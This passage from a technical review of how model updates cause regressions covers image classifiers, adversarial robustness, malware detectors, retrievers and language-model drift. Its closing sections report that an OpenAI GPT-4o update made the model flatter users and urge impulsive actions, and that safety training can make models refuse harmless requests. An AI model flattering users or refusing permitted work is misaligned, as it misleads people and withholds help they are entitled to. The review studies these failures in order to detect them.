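For example, "cat" might be an old class and "dog" a new one, with k = 1.5. For a picture of a cat, the network correctly scores "cat" 2.0 and "dog" 1.0. But the loss adds 1.5 to the dog score, raising it to 2.5, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. The 1.5 is not added once the network is deployed, so "cat" has a wider lead than ordinary training would have given it.

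The same head start harms the new class. If a picture of a dog gets those same scores, the head start puts "dog" ahead by 2.5 to 2.0 in the loss, so training does less to improve the result. In service there is no head start, and the model answers "cat". To limit this damage, the engineer first trains an ordinary reference model on all the classes, then trains the final model with focal distillation from both the old model and the reference model.

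The paper also compares these training methods, in what appears to be the latest published comparison. The old ResNet-18 was trained on half of ImageNet's classes and had an error of 25.55%, and the new one was trained on all of them. The error on new classes can be calculated from the other two error rates because each half of the classes has the same number of test images.

| Training method | Error, old classes | Error, new classes | Error, all classes | Negative flips |
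|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.40% | 37.4% | 32.88% | 9.15% |
| Focal distillation | 27.73% | 37.7% | 32.69% | 8.09% |
| ELODI | 27.28% | 37.0% | 32.13% | 7.61% |
| Margin-preserving | 24.68% | 40.8% | 32.76% | 6.09% |

Margin-preserving training had the fewest flips and slightly lower overall error than ordinary training. But its error on the new classes, which were the reason for the update, was 3.5 percentage points higher. On CIFAR-100 the difference was about 5 points. An owner who cares equally about all classes might prefer ELODI, which had the lowest overall error both here and when the update moved to ResNet-50. However, ELODI needs at least nine new training runs, compared with two for margin-preserving training.

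The team that proposed the winning method ran this comparison and chose k separately for each dataset. They used ELODI with an ordinary old model, which probably explains part of the gap between its results here and its earlier ones. In a test with a more modern network, a vision transformer, margin-preserving training reduced negative flips from 7.08% to 3.26%, while ELODI reduced them to 4.97%. The researchers retrained only the final layer, so the test is weak evidence about updating a whole vision transformer.

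### Choosing which examples to label

Engineers can also influence flips through the data they add. In active learning, a program picks the unlabelled examples that seem most useful, people label them, and engineers retrain the model. Benkert and colleagues restrict the choice to images that appear to be negative flips. Their program, RoSE, ranks the unlabelled images on which the last two versions of the model disagree, using a score that tends to be high for errors. It uses accuracy on a small labelled validation set to decide how many to keep. An ordinary selection rule then chooses which of those to label.

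On CINIC-10, a collection of small photographs, with about 20,600 labelled training images, adding RoSE to one common rule raised accuracy from 63.5% to 64.6% and reduced negative flips from 10.1% to 8.9%. With a second rule, RoSE reduced negative flips from 9.4% to 8.8%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 64.6% to 64.3%. Results were less consistent on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and with one rule RoSE had fewer flips in only 21% of rounds. The validation sets also need labels. For CIFAR-100 they took up 5,000 images, or 10% of the original training set, which is about as many as five rounds of selection add.

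### Whether fewer flips mean slower improvement

If a method avoids negative flips but leaves the new model's error unchanged, each flip avoided also means one fewer of the old model's mistakes corrected. In that respect, preserving old answers holds the new model back. The owner may still value the update for being more predictable, but it is no more accurate.

Keeping the old model's correct answers can mean losing a larger number of corrections. For banking questions with more examples, averaging the weights reduced negative flips from 1.6% to 0.8% compared with fine-tuning alone, but it also reduced positive flips from 5.1% to 3.5%, losing two corrections for each old answer it saved.

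Distillation reduces the new model's accuracy most when the old model is weak. Zhao and colleagues trained an old ResNet-18 on half of the ImageNet images in each class and a new ResNet-50 on all of them. Focal distillation reduced negative flips from 3.52% to 2.65%, but it raised the new model's error from 24.66% to 33.06%, almost as high as the old model's 34.26%. Yan and colleagues tested a similar update, and error rose less, from 23.81% to 27.90%. That rise still cancelled about a third of the improvement, while flips fell by roughly one percentage point.

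ELODI largely avoids the trade-off because it holds the new model close to an ensemble of new models, which is more accurate than any of its members. In the half-data update, it had 23.10% error and 2.21% negative flips, better than ordinary training on both. In the plain update to ResNet-50, it halved the negative flips while positive flips stayed at about 10%, though its old model was slightly less accurate, which left more errors to correct. An owner who can do the extra training therefore does not have to accept a less accurate model to get fewer negative flips.

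## When an update makes some inputs easier to attack

Focal distillation, ELODI and weight averaging are all designed to preserve correct answers to unaltered inputs. An update can keep all those answers and still make some of the inputs easier to attack, even when the new model has a lower robust error than the old one.

### Robustness negative flips

A robustness negative flip is an input on which testers find no successful attack against the old model but do find one against the new model. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues introduced the term in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, which first appeared in 2024 and came out in an extended journal version in 2025. They define the rate as

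(1/m) Σⱼ 1[old(xⱼ′) = yⱼ and new(xⱼ″) ≠ yⱼ],

where m is the number of test inputs, yⱼ is the right label, and old(·) and new(·) are the labels that the two models give. The bracket counts 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. xⱼ′ is the altered input that an attack produces against the old model, and xⱼ″ is the one that a fresh attack produces against the new model, within the same budget.

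Adversarial training made the point (0.05, 0.4) easier to attack in the two-input model that it changed from 2a − b to a − 0.2b. The attacker can again move each input by up to 0.05. The point belongs to class 0, so its score should be negative. Its old score is −0.30, and the attacker can raise it by at most 0.15, to −0.15, so every permitted attack fails. Its new score is −0.03, so the new model still classifies the unaltered point correctly, but the attacker can raise the score by 0.06, to 0.03, which changes the answer.

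Comparing the two versions on unaltered inputs would not reveal this flip. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the old model resisted attack and the new model was wrong even without an attack on at most about 0.03% of the test images. Ordinary negative flips and robustness negative flips therefore affected almost entirely different images.

Testers also have to run a new attack on each model. In the example, the altered point (0.10, 0.35) is the worst case for both models, because both scores rise with a and fall with b. But two real networks can be vulnerable to different alterations, so one designed to fool the old network may have no effect on the new one. Testers who only reused stored alterations would probably count too few flips.

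### How weak attacks distort the count

A failed attack does not prove that no attack exists. Suppose a tester uses a weak attack that changes only b. At (0.05, 0.4), this attack raises the new score from −0.03 to −0.02, so it fails and the tester misses the flip.

The opposite error occurs at (0.1, 0.3), the class-0 point that the new model gets wrong even without an attack. A full attack could fool the old model there, but changing b alone raises the old model's score only to −0.05, so the tester records the old model as resistant and wrongly counts a robustness negative flip. A weak attack on the old model overstates the number of flips, while a weak attack on the new model hides some. Using the same attack on both does not make the errors cancel, since it may work better on one model than on the other.

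A model's measured robustness can depend on the choice of attack. In an example from Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench*, a copy of the documentation for a public benchmark of robust classifiers, one model classified 58% of 50 images correctly under a basic attack and 52% under two stronger attacks.

A robustness certificate would remove this uncertainty, because it proves that no alteration within the budget changes the model's answer. The calculation for the old model at (0.05, 0.4) is a certificate because it covers every permitted movement. Proofs are much harder for large networks, and for some images a tester may have neither a proof nor a successful attack. The tester could then report a range. For example, if 60 of 2,000 images have a certificate for the old model and a successful attack on the new one, and another 50 are undecided, the true rate is between 3% and 5.5%.

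### Replacing one robust model with another

Angioni and colleagues took seven CIFAR-10 classifiers that other groups had trained to resist attacks, and ranked them from M1, the least robust, to M7. They attacked each one on 2,000 test images using 50 steps of AutoPGD, which could change each colour value by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

They then counted the flips for every possible replacement, without further training. In the 21 cases where the new model was more robust than the old one, between 2.5% and 6.3% of images were robustness negative flips. For example, replacing M2 with M5 reduced robust error from 44.05% to 40.65%, but 105 of the 2,000 images became open to attack.

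These rates depend on how well AutoPGD performed. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* tests models with AutoAttack, which combines attacks that use the model's weights with attacks that use only its outputs. AutoAttack found more successful attacks than AutoPGD did on all seven models.

| Model | Robust error, AutoPGD | Robust error, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 44.15% | 50.75% |
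| M2 | 44.05% | 46.49% |
| M3 | 41.55% | 46.58% |
| M4 | 40.90% | 42.91% |
| M5 | 40.65% | 45.08% |
| M6 | 39.45% | 41.96% |
| M7 | 36.70% | 40.47% |

The benchmark's figures appear to come from all 10,000 test images, so about a point of each gap could be due to sampling. But the gaps range from 2.0 to 6.6 points and change the ranking. Replacing M4 with M5 is a small improvement under AutoPGD but a loss of about two points under AutoAttack.

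Even so, the flips are probably real. AutoAttack raised M2's robust error by about 2.4 points. If all of those extra images were among the 5.25% counted as flips in the update to M5, about 2.8% would still be flips. A stronger attack on M5 could only increase that figure. The study is good evidence that robustness negative flips are common, but the exact rates are uncertain.

### Adding attacks to the penalty

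Focal distillation matches the old model's scores on unaltered images, which gives little information about scores on nearby images. In the two-input example, the new score, 10a − 2b, equals the old score of −0.30 at (0.05, 0.4), so the distillation penalty there is zero. But an attacker can raise the new score by 0.60, to 0.30, by moving the input to (0.10, 0.35). The old score at that point is −0.15, so a penalty computed there would detect the difference.

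Robustness-congruent adversarial training computes its penalties on attacked images. It minimises

Σᵢ max [γ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ′)) + α D(f(xᵢ′), f_src(xᵢ′)) + β cᵢ D(f(xᵢ′), f_old(xᵢ′))],

where the maximum is over altered versions xᵢ′ of each training image within the budget. D is the distance between two models' class scores that focal distillation uses, and the weights α, β and γ add up to 1. cᵢ is 1 if the old model classifies the altered image correctly and 0 if it does not.

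The γ term is ordinary adversarial training on the correct label. The α term keeps the network close to the source model, f_src, the more robust replacement that the owner already has. Training starts from f_src's weights, and the α term is meant to preserve that model's advantages on all images. The β term keeps the network close to the old model, but only on altered images that the old model classifies correctly.

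As written, the formula evaluates the old model on only one altered version of each image, chosen to cause errors in the network being trained. A different alteration of the same image might still fool the old model, so the β term, which is meant to preserve the old model's protection, can also apply to images where it had none.

The researchers fine-tuned each replacement on 40,000 training images for 12 passes. To save time, they used a one-step attack during training, which is weaker than the 50-step attack in the test. They also tried a simpler method that computes the focal distillation loss on attacked images, with the old model as the only reference. The table gives the results for the update from M2 to M5. M2 had 15.48% ordinary error and 44.05% robust error.

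| Update method | Ordinary error | Negative flips | Robust error | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replacement | 12.89% | 3.27% | 40.65% | 5.25% |
| Focal distillation | 5.35% | 1.12% | 84.05% | 40.35% |
| Focal distillation on attacked images | 8.81% | 1.65% | 47.00% | 8.35% |
| Robustness-congruent training | 11.81% | 2.27% | 40.45% | 4.85% |

An owner who tested only unaltered images would choose focal distillation, which had the lowest error and the fewest negative flips. But it also made 807 of the 2,000 images newly vulnerable to attack. Fine-tuning on unaltered images had largely removed the robustness that M5 gained from adversarial training.

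### The size of the improvement

Robustness-congruent training clearly avoids the damage that focal distillation does, but it is less clearly better than plain replacement, which requires no training. In the update from M2 to M5, it reduced robustness negative flips from 105 images to 97.

Over ten updates, the average reduction in the flip rate was 0.18 percentage points, from 4.93% to 4.75%, or about four images in 2,000. The rate fell in seven updates and rose in three. The largest reduction was 0.85 points, and the rate rose by one point in the update from M6 to M7. The journal version repeatedly resamples the test images and estimates that a single flip rate has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. The difference between two methods tested on the same images may vary less, but the paper doesn't estimate it.

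The study's own figures are also inconsistent by more than 0.18 points. For any two models, the flip rate from switching one way minus the flip rate from switching back should equal the difference in robust error. The published rates are off by up to 0.35 points, or seven images, possibly because separate runs of the attack gave slightly different results.

The choice of updates may also have slightly favoured the method. The researchers started with 14 updates that improved both accuracy and robustness, and kept the ten in which plain replacement caused the most robustness negative flips. More importantly, they did not test the replacement models after the same adversarial fine-tuning without the β term, so even a real improvement could come from the extra training rather than the comparison with the old model.

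The evidence that the method reduces ordinary negative flips is stronger. Their rate fell in all ten updates, from an average of 2.87% to 1.87%, while average robust error rose by only 0.29 points. For an owner who already has a more robust replacement, the method therefore seems more useful for keeping correct answers on ordinary inputs, with little loss of robustness, than for preventing robustness negative flips.

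The journal version adds four updates between ImageNet models, with somewhat better results. The attacker's budget was 4/255 and the test set had 5,000 images. Robustness negative flips fell in every update, and the average of the four published results fell from 2.44% to 1.88%, or by about 28 images. (The paper's summary gives a reduction of 0.66 points, which does not match its individual results.) But the fine-tuning used 36,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, which the replacement models had presumably not trained on, so new data could explain part of the gain. Focal distillation on attacked images led to even fewer robustness negative flips in two of the four updates.

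The researchers also ran the four ImageNet updates in sequence, using each new model as the old model for the next update. Robustness-congruent training kept the rate between 1.6% and 2.0% each time. These rates compare each version only with the one before. If different images flipped at every step and none recovered, about 7% would have lost their protection by the end. An owner who updates often should therefore also compare the latest version with much older ones.

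### What the theorem proves

Angioni and colleagues also prove a theorem about learning under a limit on regression. Let L(f) be a model's average loss over all inputs the system could receive, and L₀(f) its average loss over the inputs the old model handled correctly. If the loss counts errors under attack, L₀(f) is the share of previously protected inputs that are now open to attack. The ideal model f* has the lowest L of all models that satisfy the limit L₀ ≤ ε.

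An engineer has only n training examples, of which the old model handled n₀ correctly. Let B(n) be a limit on how far any available model's average loss on n examples can be from its true average, except with a small probability. The engineer picks the model f̂ with the lowest average training loss among those whose average on the n₀ examples is at most ε + B(n₀). Then, with high probability,

L(f̂) − L(f*) ≤ 2B(n) and L₀(f̂) ≤ ε + 2B(n₀).

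The ideal model satisfies the loosened limit on the training data, because its average there is at most B(n₀) above its true average. The engineer could therefore have chosen it, so f̂ does at least as well on the training data. Each model's true average can differ from its training average by up to B(n), so f̂'s true average is at most 2B(n) above the ideal model's. The second result follows because f̂'s true average on previously protected inputs is at most B(n₀) above the loosened limit.

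The theorem assumes that B(n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, normally in proportion to 1/√n. Although constraints can break such guarantees, under this assumption an engineer who limits regression can still approach the best permitted model at the usual rate. That model may be less accurate than the best model without the limit.

The theorem does not guarantee an update without flips. If B(n) were exactly 1/√n, 40,000 examples would leave an allowance of one percentage point, and reducing it to 0.18 points would take about 1.2 million examples. The provable limits for large networks are usually much looser.

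The theorem also assumes that the engineer finds the best model and that every attack finds the worst alteration, while real training only approximates both. It requires the training data to be independent of the old model, although the two versions often learn from the same data. The researchers say that a more complicated proof could avoid this requirement. The theorem puts a limit on errors, whereas the β term penalises distance from the old model's scores. The researchers apply the same argument to focal distillation, so the theorem can't explain why their own method preserved robustness better.

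### Models that keep learning

Robustness can also decline when engineers keep training one model on new material. In robust models, the loss typically changes little when an attacker alters the input slightly. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*, found that continued training removes this property. Without it, a small change to the input can have a large effect, as in the steep score 10a − 2b, where raising a by 0.1 raises the score by 1. Their method, FLAIR, tries to preserve the property and performed significantly better than the alternatives they tested. Adversarial training alone may not be enough. *Adversarial Robust Memory Based Continual Learner* (2025) reports that adding it to a model that replays stored examples increased resistance to attack but also made the model forget more about unaltered data.

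Malware detectors need frequent updates, and an update can make a detector miss old malware it used to detect. *MADAR* (2025) describes a "retrograde malware attack", in which attackers bring back such malware, perhaps slightly modified. An ordinary negative flip on a stored malware sample can therefore be a security failure in itself.

*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) counted such flips in detectors updated with each new three months' worth of apps. The study used stored samples and ran no new attacks on the detectors. The table compares plain fine-tuning with fine-tuning plus focal distillation. It reports flips as the average share of malware samples that went from detected to missed at each update.

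| Detector and dataset | Flips, plain | Flips, focal distillation | Malware detected, plain | Malware detected, focal distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ELSA | 3.17% | 1.05% | 84.00% | 83.68% |
| Small network, TESSERACT | 2.92% | 1.75% | 84.89% | 81.30% |
| Deeper network, ELSA | 7.08% | 3.35% | 76.33% | 63.90% |

For the small network on ELSA, focal distillation removed two-thirds of the flips with almost no loss in performance. For the deeper network, it halved them, but the detector also missed far more malware overall. Part of that reduction may not be a real improvement, because a detector that catches less malware has fewer detections to lose.

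Fine-tuning the small network on all the accumulated ELSA data gave 1.16% flips and detected 87.08% of the malware, so it seems the better choice where it is feasible. Ghiani and colleagues consider it impractical for antivirus companies that receive hundreds of thousands of new samples a day.

Their results do not cover malware that an attacker has modified to evade the new detector. Focal distillation made image classifiers much easier to attack, so a company that uses it for malware detection should separately test whether malware can be modified to evade the new detector and still work. Ghiani and colleagues leave robustness-congruent training for malware detectors to future work.

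## Finding regressions in language models

A malware detector's verdict on an app is either right or wrong, but a language model returns text, so an engineer comparing two versions may have to decide whether two differently worded answers are equally good. The same version can also answer a prompt differently on two occasions, which produces apparent flips even though the model hasn't changed.

### Why text is harder to compare

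Some tasks have a clear test. An engineer can check the final number in a maths solution, or run a generated program against unit tests. A summary or a piece of advice has many acceptable versions, so companies often use another language model, called a judge, to grade it.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a judge's mistakes largely cancel if it makes the same ones before and after an update. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. If the share of good answers falls from 80% to 75%, the judge's acceptance rate falls from 78% to about 74%, which reveals most of the loss. But the new version might also write longer, more confident answers, so that the judge accepts 30% of the bad ones. The acceptance rate then rises to about 79%, and the loss looks like a small gain. Somebody should therefore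 check a sample of the judge's decisions on both versions.

Randomness can also make a model seem to regress when it hasn't changed. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each at random according to the probabilities it has computed. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. If a version answers a question correctly 80% of the time, comparing two of its runs will show a negative flip 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). Keeping only the prompts that the old version got right on a single run doesn't help, because the same version would get 20% of such prompts wrong on the next run.

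A company that uses a model over the internet may not know that the model has changed. Kaplan notes that providers update models without changing their names, and cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Measuring the noise before the change

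An engineer can separate an update's effects from this noise by sampling each version repeatedly:

1. Request both versions by dated identifiers, where the provider offers them, and fix the settings. These include the temperature, the length limit and the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that precede a user's message. If the provider plans to withdraw the old version, collect its answers first.
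2. Run each version on every prompt, for example ten times.
3. Mix the answers together and grade them all in the same way, without showing the grader which version wrote which.
4. Calculate how often two runs of the same version disagree about a prompt, one being right and the other wrong.
5. Test whether runs of different versions disagree more often than that.
6. Run the prompts that seem to have deteriorated again, since some of them will have looked worse by chance.

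The natural baseline is how often two runs of the old version disagree, but comparing against it can miss a change. Let p be the old version's chance of answering a prompt correctly and q the new version's. Two runs of the old version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), two runs of the new one with probability 2q(1 − q), and one run of each with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). If p is 0.5 and q is 0.1, an old run and a new one disagree half the time, just as two old runs do, even though the update has broken most of the correct answers.

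Including the new version's disagreement with itself solves this. Subtracting the average of the two within-version figures from the between-version figure leaves

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)²,

which is zero only if the two chances are equal. In the example it is 0.5 − 0.34 = 0.16, or 0.4². To test whether the excess over all prompts is more than luck, the engineer can pool the 20 answers to each prompt, deal them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculate. If fewer than 5% of 1,000 such shuffles give an excess as large as the real one, the versions probably differ. The excess has no direction, so the engineer then looks separately at the prompts that got worse.

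*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared small open models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, using ten sampled runs per question. Replacing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 raised average accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, but accuracy reliably fell on 10.3% of the questions and rose on 11.0%. Replacing Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3 raised average accuracy by 2.8 points, with declines on 12.7% of the questions and improvements on 15.3%. Llama 3.1's losses were concentrated in physics and Qwen 3's in law.

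Some of the smaller changes are probably noise. Cacioli uses one estimate of noise for all the questions in a comparison, so a change of two answers in ten counts as reliable. But if a version gets a question right half the time, two sets of ten runs of it will differ by two or more correct answers in about half of cases. The larger changes are less likely to be noise, because chance would produce a difference of five or more at most about 4% of the time. Among the questions that counted as changed, the median change was five answers in ten for Llama and nine in ten for Qwen.

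Running each Llama version only once, at temperature zero, missed 42% of the changes that repeated sampling had found. A quarter of the changes that the single runs did find were not reliable under repeated sampling. But repeated sampling is not always the better test, because if a product runs at temperature zero, its users receive exactly those single answers. A change in those answers is then real even if the underlying probabilities barely moved.

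Kaplan's method begins with a null test, which compares two samples of output from the same model and should find no difference. The test prompts came in groups of six paraphrases, and Kaplan counted each group as one observation. Most of the noise came from the model being tested rather than from the judge, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

The settings also affected which regressions the test could detect. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice with a rising share of subtly harmful examples. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the examples were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. An owner whose customers can turn reasoning off should therefore test with it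 on and off. In a preliminary run covering seven types of behaviour, the overall score did not change even though two of the types had clearly shifted.

### Choosing which prompts to recheck

Running every prompt ten times and grading the results takes a lot of work, so it would help to know which prompts an update is likely to have broken. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested whether signals from the models could identify these prompts. The main experiments covered five updates between open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2 to 2.5, Qwen 2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 and Gemma 1.1 to 2. A sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, served as an extreme case because the new model was much stronger.

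The simplest signal was the new model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its chosen option or, for longer answers, the average log-probability of its tokens. Other signals compared the new model with the old one. One was likelihood drift, which is large when the new model gives its own answer a much higher probability than the old model does. Others compared the models' full token probabilities and their internal representations.

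A second signal is useful only if it predicts flips better together with confidence than confidence does alone. To test this, the researchers divided the questions the old model had answered correctly into five parts. They fitted a simple predictor of flips to four parts, once with confidence alone and once with the second signal added, and tested both predictors on the fifth. They repeated this until each part had served as the test. The score is again the area under the ROC curve, here for ranking flips above questions that the new model also answered correctly, so random guessing scores 0.5.

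The table gives the range over the five updates. Flip rates are shares of the questions that the old model got right.

| Benchmark | Flip rate | Score with confidence alone | Change from adding likelihood drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 24.7–29.3% | 0.82–0.85 | not applicable |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 29.4–47.2% | 0.65–0.74 | not applicable |
| GSM8K (simpler maths) | 2.6–23.6% | 0.62–0.78 | −0.065 to +0.037 |
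| MATH (harder maths) | 5.2–55.2% | 0.57–0.68 | −0.007 to +0.079 |
| HumanEval (code) | 10.4–25.4% | 0.42–0.80 | −0.112 to +0.215 |
| MBPP (code) | 10.1–14.0% | 0.62–0.79 | −0.023 to +0.103 |

Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and was usually enough for simpler maths. Likelihood drift and comparing token probabilities helped more often with code and harder maths, but not for every update. The largest gain was on HumanEval with the Gemma update, where confidence did worse than guessing and there were only 17 flips to learn from. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one.

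The distance between the two models' probabilities for the options did much better as a signal on multiple-choice questions, scoring 0.94 or higher on MMLU-Pro. However, if the old answer was right, any change of answer is a flip, so this signal mostly detects that the answer changed, which an engineer who has run both versions can see directly.

The scores also depend on the engineer already knowing which questions the old model got right. Without that knowledge, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because the new model is also unsure about many questions that both versions get wrong.

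The researchers then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. For the Qwen 2 to 2.5 update on GSM8K, ranking questions by confidence caught 40% of the flips. For the Llama update on MBPP, confidence caught 15.4% and likelihood drift caught 30.8%. The researchers picked these signals after seeing the results, so an owner should expect somewhat worse results on a new update.

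An owner with 10,000 prompts, 400 of them broken, might have time to recheck 1,000. Choosing at random would find about 40 of the broken ones. A signal that catches 40% of them would find 160, and one that catches 15.4% would find 62. Ranking prompts therefore seems worthwhile, but even the better signal would miss 240 broken prompts. It would be sensible to pick the signal using a labelled sample from the same update, and to choose some of the 1,000 prompts at random to estimate how many broken ones the ranking missed. Customers of closed models have fewer options because these signals require model internals that they can't access.

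Engineers who control the weights can instead try to prevent the flips. In 2024 Echterhoff and colleagues proposed MUSCLE, which trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to make a new language model compatible with the old one. According to Cacioli, it reduced negative flips by up to 40%, so most remained even in the best case. Cacioli also classes MUSCLE with work that counts flips from single runs, so some of the flips it removed may have been near ties rather than large changes.

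### Replacing the search component

Some updates change a system's answers without changing its language model. Many products first search a collection of documents and then give the model the best passages along with the question. The program that finds the passages is called the retriever, and a new retriever can miss evidence that the old one found.

*RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) measured regressions when a neural retriever replaced BM25, a long-established method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. It tested three neural retrievers (BGE, E5 and SPLADE) and counted a query as a success if at least one relevant passage was among the first ten. On Natural Questions, a set of 3,452 queries, BM25 succeeded on 1,600 and E5 on 2,959, but E5 failed on 63 queries where BM25 had succeeded. The three retrievers lost 3.9% to 6.1% of BM25's successes on this set, 1.9%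 to 2.4% on HotpotQA and 9.2% to 12.4% on FiQA, a set of financial questions. When only the first passage counted, the loss ranged from 8.6% to 37.5%.

For comparison, Irankhah and Arif made small changes to BM25's settings. These lost 20 and 23 of the 1,600 successes on Natural Questions, while switching to the neural retrievers lost 63 to 97, so most of the loss came from switching methods. The loss also depended on how success was defined. Many HotpotQA questions need several passages, and when the researchers required the retriever to find all of them, the loss rose to between 12.3% and 17.3%.

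Keeping BM25 running alongside its replacement reduces the number of lost queries. One method scores each passage by adding 1/(60 + rank) for each list it appears in, then returns the ten passages with the highest scores. With BGE on Natural Questions, this reduced the lost queries from 97 to 23, but it also reduced the net gain over BM25 from 1,177 queries to 873. On HotpotQA, it reduced the lost queries from 143 to 24 and slightly increased the net gain. Giving the language model both full lists keeps every passage that BM25 found, but the model may have to process 20 passages instead of ten.

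A retriever can lose a passage without changing whether the final answer is right. When a small language model answered HotpotQA questions from the retrieved passages, its answer went from right to wrong in 76 (18%) of the 424 cases where a retriever had lost the query, compared with 20 of 424 control cases where both retrievers had succeeded. In most of the other cases, the model had already been wrong with BM25's passages. Of the 79 it had answered correctly, 76 became wrong. A stronger language model would probably have had more right answers to lose, so an owner should test the final answers with the model actually in use.

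### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. In the most widely discussed result, GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Those figures come from a revised version of the study. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that the first version tested only prime numbers. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023), they found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". On a test with only primes, that change looks like a severe loss of ability. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared.

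The revised test has 500 primes and 500 composites. Its results support the critics' account of the June version, which called about 99% of the numbers composite. But the March version identified most numbers of both kinds correctly, which is hard to reconcile with the critics' finding that it was only guessing.

The prompt asked the model to reason step by step. In March GPT-4 did so, writing 638 characters on average. In June it wrote about four, just the answer. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, accuracy was 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, so most of the decline came from the June version not following the instruction.

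This fits the main argument of the critics, Narayanan and Kapoor, that a model may have an ability but not display it in response to a particular prompt. Their AI Snake Oil article, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, explains that a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat, while later fine-tuning strongly affects its behaviour. They found no evidence of lost capability, only that slightly different prompts were needed to bring it out.

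In the code test, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and with this extra text removed, the share rose from 52% to 70%. The June version would therefore have been better for a programmer reading the answers, but it would have broken a product that ran the output directly. In another test, a question-answering program extracted the right answer from GPT-4 only 1.2% of the time in March but 37.8% in June, partly because the March version had not followed the format that the program expected.

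The study is therefore good evidence of regression but weak evidence that GPT-4 had become less able. Zou himself told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general. The lost behaviour matters more to a company with a fixed prompt in its software, but the distinction is still useful because rewriting a prompt or removing formatting takes much less work than retraining.

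In the study's best-controlled result, which received less attention, GPT-3.5's answers to 27% of opinion-survey questions changed between March and June. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, the answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the changes came from the update.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

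The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately could not have revealed this combined effect, so the final model needed to be compared with the version in service.

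OpenAI's stored evaluations of the combined model, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were working on related problems.

Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. Their testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and several were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than these impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

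The user trial was not an independent check on the new reward, because OpenAI's trials look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of rating. If people tend to approve of agreeable answers, the trial results improve as training exaggerates agreement. More users would have made the results more precise without correcting this bias.

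The rollout began on 24 April and finished on the 25th. By Sunday the 27th OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

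OpenAI then committed to treating problems with deception, hallucination or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. These details come from OpenAI's own accounts, which do not include figures for how much more sycophantic the model became. The episode shows that a regression set can reveal only the loss of behaviour that somebody has thought to test. The only warning before release was the testers' vague unease, and a few days of comparing the two versions' answers to personal questions might have allowed OpenAI to measure the change behind it.

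### Refusing harmless requests

Training a model to resist misuse can make it refuse harmless requests that the old version answered. The regression set therefore needs harmless prompts, especially ones that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. The engineer counts the prompts that go from answered to refused, again allowing for variation in each version's responses to the same prompt. This count should be reported with the success rate of attacks, because a model could bring that rate to zero by refusing every prompt.

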